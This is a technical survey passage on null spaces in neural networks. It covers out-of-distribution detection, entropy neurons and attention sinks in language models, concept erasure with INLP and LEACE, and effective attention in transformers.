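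Large null components are evidently normal for familiar images too. In the best CIFAR-10 model, β was about 27 degrees, which means that 79 per cent of a typical feature's squared length lay in the null space of the other classes' weights. In the worst model, it was 96 per cent.

### What a person learns from a score

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. ViM rejected about 95 per cent of unfamiliar texture images at a threshold that also rejected 5 per cent of familiar images. If one image in a hundred were unfamiliar, a batch of 10,000 would contain 100 unfamiliar images. ViM would reject about 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about one rejected image in six would be unfamiliar.

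Even a correct alarm shows only that the input contains something the training data did not prepare the network for. In the three-feature example, (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 2) have the same logits and the same NuSA score of 0.63, but their null components point in opposite directions. The score measures how much of the feature does not affect the logits, not what that part might represent, so a new object, an odd camera angle and a faulty sensor could all produce the same score.

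The score that Zöngür and colleagues use could be slightly more informative, because it compares an image with particular training images. The closest matches would show a person what the ignored part resembles, but if the image is really unfamiliar, even those matches will be poor. SING could provide a description instead, but its translator has to learn from example images and is likely to be least reliable on inputs unlike any of them.

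## Null directions that do work inside language models

GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions almost to zero, although its shape does not require any null directions. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions by computing the matrix's singular values, which drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th.

Experiments on GPT-2, LLaMA 2 and several other models point to two uses for null directions. Some neurons lower the model's confidence by writing to them, and a signal in them lets attention heads stay inactive when their output is not needed.

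### Where the nearly null directions come from

Part of the drop could come from the way researchers prepare the weights before analysing them. The appendix by Stolfo and colleagues lists three steps that bear on the unembedding matrix:

- They multiply each column by the scale that the final LayerNorm has learned for that coordinate.
- They subtract each row's mean from that row, because LayerNorm has already removed the direction in which all coordinates change together.
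- They subtract each column's mean over the vocabulary, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit.

The appendix does not measure what each step contributes, but the two subtractions can explain at most two of the dozen small singular values. Each one removes a matrix of rank one, which can create at most one additional small singular value.

The learned scales have no such limit. If the final LayerNorm multiplies a coordinate by almost zero, the combined matrix has a nearly null direction even if the unembedding itself responds to that coordinate. That direction would still be a real property of the trained model, but it would come from the normalisation step, not the unembedding. Computing the singular values with and without the scales would show whether the scales are responsible.

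The training method also seems to matter. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open research model, that differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero at each step. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions contributing little. This is plausible, but a single pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

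The size of this null space depends on how close to null a direction must be to count. For the same GPT-2 model, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, count 40 nearly null directions, while Stolfo and colleagues use 12.

### How an ignored direction can lower confidence

A component that the unembedding ignores still counts towards the divisor in the final normalisation step. In Llama models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting their mean.

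Suppose that the stream has three coordinates and the unembedding reads only the first two, giving one logit for each of two words:

| Residual vector | Root mean square | Logits | Probability of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.15 | (1.73, 0) | 85% |
| (2, 0, 4) | 2.58 | (0.77, 0) | 68% |

Adding 4 to the ignored coordinate makes the divisor √5 times as large, so both logits shrink by that factor. The first word always remains the more likely one, but its probability falls towards 50 per cent as the addition grows. This has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting used to make a language model's output more random.

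The third coordinate is exactly null for the unembedding matrix, but it still affects the output through the normalisation. Removing it just before the normalisation would raise the probability from 68 back to 85 per cent.

Whether the change raises or lowers confidence depends on what the stream already contains. Adding −4 to the third coordinate of (2, 0, 0) lowers confidence just as adding 4 does, but adding −4 to the third coordinate of (2, 0, 4) restores the original confidence.

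In GPT-2, unlike in this example, the top word can occasionally change. The model's LayerNorm adds a learned offset after dividing, and this offset contributes the same logits to every prediction. When the other logits shrink, these fixed ones have relatively more effect on how the words rank.

### Entropy neurons

A neuron in an MLP block is one of the block's hidden values. Each neuron has a column in the down-projection, and when the neuron is active, the block adds a multiple of that column to the residual stream. A neuron in the last layer can therefore lower the model's confidence if its column is long and points along a nearly null direction.

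Katz and Belinkov (2023) observed such neurons in *VISIT* before researchers understood them. They ran 100 factual prompts through GPT-2 Medium. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. These neurons had unusually long columns, but multiplying the columns by the unembedding matrix showed no strong preference for particular words. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons add a kind of constant bias to the stream, but did not test this by intervening on them.

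Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found similar neurons by considering weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. They reasoned that a neuron with large weights must be useful enough to justify the penalty. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model.

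Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. At high values, the divisor in the final LayerNorm became much larger, but the rank of the correct next word hardly changed. Entropy rose, meaning the model spread its probability over more words, so they called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer had a column pointing almost the opposite way (a cosine of −0.886), and activating it lowered the entropy.

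They also warned that forcing a neuron to extreme values does not show what the model normally uses it for. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced entropy. The example above suggests one way this can happen. If the stream already has a large component in the opposite direction, the neuron's output cancels part of it and the divisor shrinks.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the role of the normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, which they call the total effect. They then repeated this with the divisor frozen at its original value. The remaining change is the direct effect, which reaches the output through the logits alone.

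They ran this test in GPT-2 Small on six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the last layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. All six write almost entirely into the effective null space. Across the whole layer, the neurons with the largest share of their column in that space also depended most on the normalisation.

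Their score for this dependence is 1 minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. If replacing a neuron's activation with its average changes the loss by 0.010, and by 0.002 when the divisor is frozen, the score is 80 per cent. The score is not strictly a share, because both effects are averages of absolute changes. When a neuron's two routes push the loss in opposite directions, freezing one can make the change in loss larger and the score negative.

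The scores are around 80 per cent for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Microsoft's small Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent for those of the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, most of the effect remains when the divisor is frozen, so their entropy neurons act mainly on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap, but do not identify which ones matter.

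A common method of analysis misses these neurons. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often multiply its column by the unembedding matrix and list the words it promotes. For an entropy neuron, the result is close to zero for every word, so the neuron looks unimportant.

### What makes entropy neurons active

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the model did slightly better on words it already predicted correctly, but worse when it was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B showed the same pattern.

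Repeated text is useful for studying this because it makes language models very confident. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-2 read 100-token passages twice in a row. During the second reading, the loss and entropy fell, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. Holding the strongest one at its level from the first reading cut the entropy, which repetition had already made small, by up to a further 70 per cent. For short phrases that recur naturally in web text, the reduction was up to 20 per cent.

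They traced the neuron's activity back to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The neuron's average activation during the second reading was about 9. It fell to about 4 when they forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, which mostly switches that head off.

Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated passages instead lowered the activation only to about 8. The average output contains no information about which token the head has found, but it may still indicate that the text is repeating. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to repetition itself. This cannot be the whole explanation, because inserting the same average output during the first reading did little to activate the neuron.

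GPT-2 and related models also adjust their confidence without using the null space. The same study describes "token frequency neurons", which change the logits directly to shift the prediction towards or away from each word's overall frequency in the training text.

### Where attention heads put attention they do not need

An attention head's weights on the earlier tokens must add up to one. An induction head has nothing to copy in most passages, but it still has to place its weight somewhere. Many heads place nearly all of it on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call a token that collects unneeded attention an attention sink.

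An attention head has little effect when it attends to the first token, because that token contributes very little to the head's output. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the output from attending to the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They also found neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token. When they removed the output of one layer 4 neuron from the input to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

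To use the sink, heads must be able to identify the first token. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that LLaMA 2 marks this token with a signal in the directions that least affect the unembedding's output. Cancedda had guessed that a model might instead use those directions to carry information over long distances without affecting the next prediction.

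The method orders the unembedding's input directions by their gain and splits them into 20 bands of equal size. The last band, which Cancedda calls "dark", holds 256 of the 5,120 directions in LLaMA 2 13B. This dark band is a looser notion than the null space in GPT-2, because the singular values decline only at the very end. A spectral filter keeps some bands and deletes the rest.

Cancedda applied such filters to the output of one MLP block at a time and measured the loss on 405 English texts totalling 13,268 tokens. In the 13B model, filtering layer 0 or layer 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other layer. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5 per cent of directions through.

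The reason is that the MLP block in layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the first token's residual stream. The vector stays there until the last few layers, which erase it before the unembedding is applied. The attention heads evidently read it even though it is dark. In the 7B model, the block in layer 1 adds the vector, and in the 70B model it builds up in two steps, at layers 2 and 8. It may be an example of the massive activations that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later studied, since those also persist through nearly all layers. In the 7B and 13B models, the vector also lies among the lowest-gain directions of the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector. In the 70B model, it is dark only to the unembedding.

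Deleting the dark band affects every token, so this result alone does not show that the effect comes from the first token. To isolate the first token's role, Cancedda took the part of each token's stream that a filter would have deleted at the exit of a layer and swapped it with the same part from the token at the same position in another text. The first token is the same in every text and cannot attend to later tokens, so its stream is also the same in every text and the swap does not change it. All the other tokens receive content from a different text.

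Under the swap, the last 5 per cent of directions no longer made a special difference to the loss. When Cancedda instead filtered only the first token, restoring that last band again sharply reduced the loss. The dark band therefore seems mainly to maintain the sink in these models.

The swap does not rule out every other function. It replaces each token's dark content with that of another ordinary token, and the two vectors probably have similar lengths. A function that depends only on length, such as that of entropy neurons, could therefore survive the swap. Most of the swaps also took place before the last layer, where the known entropy neurons write.

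Cancedda then tested filters that keep the dark band but delete the bands just before it. Removing 1,280 directions, a quarter of the total, after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the average loss from 2.47 to 2.74. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8.5 to 6.5 per cent. This drop is noticeable but modest for the number of directions removed.

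The effect on generated text was easier to see. Cancedda gave the model a passage about bear watching in Alaska and removed a tenth of the directions after layer 3:

| Directions removed | Continuation |
|---|---|
| The tail of both the embedding and the unembedding matrix | Strings of capital letters and numbers |
| A random selection | A question about the most beautiful thing, over and over |
| Low-gain directions, but not the last band | A coherent paragraph about grizzly bears |

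Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain why damaged models often repeat themselves. Deleting the shared tail of the two matrices was most harmful in layers 2 to 4. Somewhere between layers 20 and 25, it stopped being more harmful than deleting random directions.

A few ordinary tokens in each text also receive a lot of attention from later tokens, and they might be additional sinks. Consistent with this, they had an unusually large dark component from about layer 13 onwards. But their streams were no more similar to the first token's than other tokens' streams were, so they may be a different kind of sink or serve another purpose. The experiments covered only LLaMA 2 models without instruction tuning, and Cancedda notes that models with a different attention formula might not need a sink at all.

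### Null-space latents in sparse autoencoders

The studies so far started from a neuron or a singular vector and worked out its function. Researchers can instead start from a model's activations by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors from a long list of numbers called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. Each latent contributes one direction, which ideally stands for one recognisable feature of the text.

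Some latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent of all tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones. Some researchers regarded these dense latents as a flaw in the training method and tried to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this view on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They deleted the directions that the dense latents span from the activations, and a new autoencoder trained on what was left had very few dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense ones evidently reflect something in the model's activations.

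Sun and colleagues found that many of the dense latents involve the unembedding's effective null space, which they define as its ten directions with the lowest gain. They measured the fraction of each latent's reading direction that lies in that space and called the latent null-aligned if the fraction exceeded 20 per cent. Only 0.4 per cent of all latents were null-aligned, but 40 per cent of the dense ones were.

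A latent that just meets this threshold has 20 per cent of its length in the null space, which is only 4 per cent of its squared length. The 20 per cent is well above chance, because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 residual dimensions and a random direction would have about 7 per cent of its length in any ten of them. But most of what the latent reads may still lie outside the null space, so its alignment alone is weak evidence of what it does.

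An intervention by Sun and colleagues is more informative. They took null-aligned latents above a higher threshold of 30 per cent, removed the content of the residual stream along one latent's direction at a time, and compared the change in entropy with that for 50 random latents. Some of the null-aligned latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and one stood out from the rest. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, and the change was much smaller when they froze the divisor of the final RMSNorm, which is the same signature that entropy neurons have.

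Another latent points in nearly the opposite direction to that one. Latent activations cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. The pair's combined activity correlated strongly with the model's entropy. Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar opposed pair among the neurons of GPT-2 Medium.

Other null-aligned latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track the attention-sink signal. If so, they would be picking up a remnant of a signal that can no longer affect attention, because no attention layer follows the point where this autoencoder reads the stream. The vocabulary items that null-aligned latents promote do not help identify their function, since most of them rarely appeared in training. Across all types, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half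 of the dense latents they found.

### Entropy neurons and copying from the context

The link with induction heads suggested that entropy neurons might limit how much a model copies from its context. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on five models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. They selected neurons that had a nearly uniform effect on the logits and a large part of their output weight column in the effective null space. They dropped the older requirement of large weights because the neurons that met these two criteria in Llama 3 8B had relatively small weights. Small weights make it harder for a neuron to increase the norm of the residual stream, so these neurons may not have the same function as those in GPT-2. The study does not include a test with a frozen divisor, which would show whether they do.

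Each prompt stated something false and then asked for it again, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy the context ("Italy"), answer from memory ("France") or give some other answer. Tighidet and colleagues set the entropy neurons to their average activation and counted how many answers changed. As a baseline, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons. The table gives the baseline averages in brackets:

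| Model | All answers that changed | From memory to context | From another answer to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. In every model, more answers changed than for at least 91 per cent of the random sets, so the neurons have some influence on the choice of answer. But no more than one answer in a hundred changed. In four of the models, most of the shift towards the context came from answers that were neither copied nor remembered. The paper's example, a switch from "France" to "Italy", was less common than under the random baseline in three of the five models.

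At least in Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, these changes must come from the small direct effect that the neurons have on the logits, not from the mechanism that gave entropy neurons their name. Neurons in the last layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. Both models use RMSNorm, which has no offset, so the neurons' effect through the normalisation is to scale all the logits by the same factor. This scaling does not change which word is most probable, and the models always gave their most probable word.

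That direct effect can become large if the activations are extreme. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed the neurons of Llama 3 8B at three standard deviations above their average, or at the highest observed value if that was lower, 99.5 per cent of the answers changed. At the corresponding low value, 0.9 per cent did. In GPT-2, setting each neuron to its most common activation changed 93.8 per cent of the answers, while setting each to its average changed 0.3 per cent. The unembedding's gain along these directions is small but not zero, so a long enough vector can still have a large effect.

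## Removing a concept through the null space of a probe

Entropy neurons and attention sinks depend on null spaces in a network's own weights. The best-known interpretive use of null-space projection instead involves the matrix of a probe, a separate small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations to see whether they encode some property. For example, a probe might predict a person's gender from a language model's activations for their biography.

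Projecting an activation onto the null space of a probe keeps only the part that doesn't affect the probe's output. The probe can then no longer detect the concept. The network's output can also change, because the rest of the network may use the part that was removed. This differs from null removal, which discards only the part of an activation that has no effect on a layer's output. Researchers use the projection either to stop a classifier from relying on a concept or to test whether it does.

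### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the standard method, iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's null space.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

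If the concept has two values, the probe has a single weight vector w, and the projection is the same residual that Pattichis and Pattichis compute for a single neuron:

```
Px = x − ((w·x)/‖w‖²) w
```

Since w·Px = 0 for every x, the probe gives every activation the same score. One round is rarely enough because several directions usually carry some information about the concept. Each round removes one dimension, and the final activations lie in the null space of every probe.

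Suppose that activations have two coordinates, the first related to gender and the second to profession, and that the first probe has weights (1, 1):

| Person | Share of data | Activation | Probe's score | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 37.5% | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Woman, surgeon | 12.5% | (3, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| Man, nurse | 12.5% | (−3, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2) |
| Man, surgeon | 37.5% | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0) |

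The probe identifies everyone's gender, and the projection sets all its scores to zero. But a new probe with weights (1, −1) can still separate the female surgeons from the male nurses. A second round removes that direction too, which leaves nothing, because the space had only two dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, a collection of vectors for individual words. They labelled words as male or female by their position along the line between "he" and "she", so a linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, the probe's accuracy was 49.3 per cent. Choosing directions by training probes worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "mother" and "father", reduced it only to 80.7 per cent.

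They then used a classifier to predict people's professions from about 393,000 online biographies, using activations from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier was right about women and about men. INLP with 300 probes cut the typical gap between these two rates from 0.184 to 0.095. Overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

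### Amnesic probing

A successful probe shows that activations encode a property, but the network may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the network uses the property by removing it with INLP, passing the edited activations to the rest of the network, and measuring how the predictions change.

They removed six grammatical properties and other labels from BERT's last layer. In the main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 per cent. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

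| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
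| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

How well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much removing it hurt word prediction (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87), though six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship. For example, probes decoded phrase boundaries well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet removing them did not hurt word prediction. BERT may still have used them in earlier layers, since removing them from some middle layers did reduce its accuracy when the words were hidden.

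The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions does great damage.

A second control gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. This should restore accuracy if the removal destroyed only the chosen property. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had evidently removed other useful information as well.

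### Correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. In the biography example, the first coordinate alone separates women from men, but some activations are then only 1 unit from the dividing line. With weights of (1, 1), every activation is about 1.41 units away. Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, which favour a wide margin, so such a probe would use profession as well as gender.

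One round of INLP then gives female nurses and male surgeons the same activation, (0, 0). A classifier that predicts profession from the second coordinate can no longer distinguish the two groups, although it never used gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Applying INLP should not have changed their accuracy. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on negation.

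Stopping the removal early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was before. In a synthetic task where the concept and the answer agreed in 80 per cent of cases, the classifier's sensitivity increased before its accuracy dropped. By then, changing the concept in the input changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Removing random directions would not expose this problem, because random directions are less likely to carry information about the task. Giving the gender labels back is a better safeguard, since they can make up for lost information about profession only to the extent that gender and profession are correlated.

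### LEACE and the least damaging edit

INLP can also remove far more dimensions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing other relations between words less.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain why one projection can be enough to remove a concept. They prove that linear probes trained with the usual loss functions learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. With these losses, a linear probe can do no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its class average, so when the averages are identical, it can do no better than always making the same prediction.

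Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, their formula reduces to

```
r(x) = x − ((β·(x − μ))/(β·δ)) δ        β = Σ⁻¹δ
```

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. β points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore also removes everything that this probe uses, but it moves the activations along δ, whereas INLP moves them at right angles to the probe's boundary.

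In the biography example, β points along (1, 1), like the INLP probe, and δ is (3, 1):

| Person | Original activation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Woman, surgeon | (3, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Women and men now both average (0, 0). The second coordinate is still positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon, so the profession classifier works as before.

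To remove information about 18 parts of speech, LEACE reduced the rank of BERT's activations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank by 360, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than guessing.

Because LEACE changes representations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a language model, which they call concept scrubbing. Removing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older linear method raised the error to 3.24, so estimates of how much a model uses a concept depend heavily on the erasure method.

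Even LEACE's figures may be too high. In Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting from word frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself make a model worse than that, so the edits probably also produced activations that later layers could not process properly.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

All four activations in the last table are different, so a nonlinear probe could still identify everyone's gender. In GloVe embeddings, a small neural network recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy after INLP had reduced a linear probe to chance. The later layers of a network are nonlinear too, so if amnesic probing finds that removing a concept has no effect, those layers may be using what remains of it.

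LEACE also equalises the averages only over the whole dataset. Among the nurses in the example, the second coordinate is 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men, so a linear probe trained only on nurses would separate the women from the men perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global protection from protection within each class of the main task. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated the problem in their biography experiment, where they trained each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

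Even a linear rule can sometimes predict gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Guessing "woman" whenever the second coordinate is positive is right 75 per cent of the time, because three quarters of the women are nurses and three quarters of the men are surgeons. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because the male nurses and female surgeons lie farther from zero and cancel out the others on average.

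If profession and gender are correlated, any erasure method that perfectly preserves information about profession also preserves some information about gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that keeps the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. This preserves more of the information needed for the task but cannot remove the correlation between profession and gender.

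Belrose and colleagues' results on biographies show how such clues can matter. LEACE reduced the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

### Evaluations since 2025

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word accuracy, which again started at 94 per cent:

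| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with INLP, so the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With LEACE, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions. Projection along differences between averages gave similar results.

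However, the random control may have been unfair to INLP. For grammatical relations, the control removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which would delete everything. INLP's own directions overlap, and in a version of the test with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the rank of the activations by only 425. A fair control would match the loss of rank instead of the number of directions. LEACE removed at most 45 directions, so this problem hardly affects its results.

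Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend the newer methods, but INLP remains common. They counted 125 citations of INLP since 2024 in papers that mention neither alternative.

Tests on newer language models also suggest that removing a few well-chosen directions works better than removing many. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase a signal that indicates whether a model's answer is correct. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe detected this signal with an AUROC of 0.94 before erasure. Thirty-two rounds of INLP reduced this to 0.73. RLACE, which optimises the projection against a competing probe, reduced it to 0.48, about chance, by removing one direction. INLP's probes may have overfitted, since the first probe on GPT-2 scored a perfect 1.00 on its training data.

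LEACE's guarantee is also weaker on new data, where the class averages may not match exactly. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), new probes still had balanced accuracies of 66 and 73 per cent after LEACE removed one direction, compared with 89 and 93 per cent after a random direction was removed. The study generated no text from the edited activations, so it does not show whether the erasure changed the model's behaviour.

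Linear erasure has clearer practical value when the edited vectors are the final output. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about a document's language from the vectors that search systems compare. This made it easier to match summaries of the same Swiss court case in different languages, except in one instance where matching was already perfect.

Using erasure to explain a prediction is harder, partly because it is unclear what an erased activation represents. *LIBERTy* (2026) used LEACE only on a dataset about disease symptoms, where a symptom can be absent. Gender and occupation have no obvious equivalent to an absent symptom. LEACE moves the group averages to a common point, which need not correspond to any real person or text.

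Much of the newer work also tries to remove nonlinear information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation to weaken the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. In tests that include 13 language models, they report that nonlinear probes recover less of the concept when this step is added to INLP or LEACE. Even if a new probe fails to find the concept, the concept may still be there. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

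## How null components mislead attention maps and patching experiments

Researchers often explain a transformer's output by showing how much attention each word received, or by copying part of an activation from one input to another and measuring how the output changes. A null component can make either explanation false. Much of an attention map may have no effect on the head's output. A copied direction may seem to carry a feature only because it combines a part that does not affect later computation with a part that the model does not normally use.

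### Why different attention weights can give the same output

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors that its value and output matrices produce, one for each token it can attend to. If the row vector a contains the attention weights and the rows of the matrix T are these vectors, the output is aT. Any change to a that T maps to zero therefore leaves the output and the model's prediction unchanged.

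Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when such changes exist. T has one row per token, but its rank cannot exceed the number of value dimensions, because every row has passed through the value matrix. When a text has more tokens (n) than a head has value dimensions (d), the null space therefore has at least n − d dimensions. Each head in BERT-base has 64 value dimensions, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 448 dimensions along which the attention weights could change without affecting the output. Unlike the null space of a weight matrix, this one changes with the text, because T does.

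Softmax makes attention weights positive and makes them sum to one, so any alternative set of weights must meet the same conditions. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternatives usually exist. Keeping the sum at one removes at most one dimension from the null space. Since every original weight is above zero, a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them all above zero. The weights can change less when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the other weights are already close to zero and can barely decrease.

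Suppose that three tokens contribute −1, 1 and 3 to a head whose output is a single number. The following weights all give an output of 1, although softmax could only approach the zeros:

| Attention weights | Output | Output if the second token contributed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 1.6 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

An attention map would credit the second token with the whole output in the first case and with none of it in the last.

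### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the null component from the attention weights, and they call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages with fewer than 64 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to its ordinary attention, as the mathematics requires. On longer passages, up to 128 tokens, the correlation between the two fell as length increased.

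Ordinary and effective attention suggest different interpretations of BERT. On average, ordinary attention peaks on the sentence separator in the middle layers and on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Both peaks disappear in effective attention. The loss of the separator peak supports earlier researchers, who suspected from gradients that attention to the separator does nothing. The separator probably serves as an attention sink.

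Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Most of the ordinary attention was on the start and separator markers or on nearby words. In the effective attention, the weight on the markers vanished, and the largest weight between distant words linked the verb "make" to a pronoun 48 positions away that refers to the same people as the verb's object. This looks like a grammatical connection that the markers had obscured, but they warn against generalising from one passage.

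Effective attention is harder to interpret than these examples suggest, because its weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In the three-token example, they are (−0.09, 0.09, 0.27). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) raises this objection and proposes "efficient" attention weights, which do form a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues had considered imposing these constraints but decided against it because the result would no longer be at right angles to the null space of T, so it would no longer isolate the part of attention that affects the output. They also think the signs may carry useful information.

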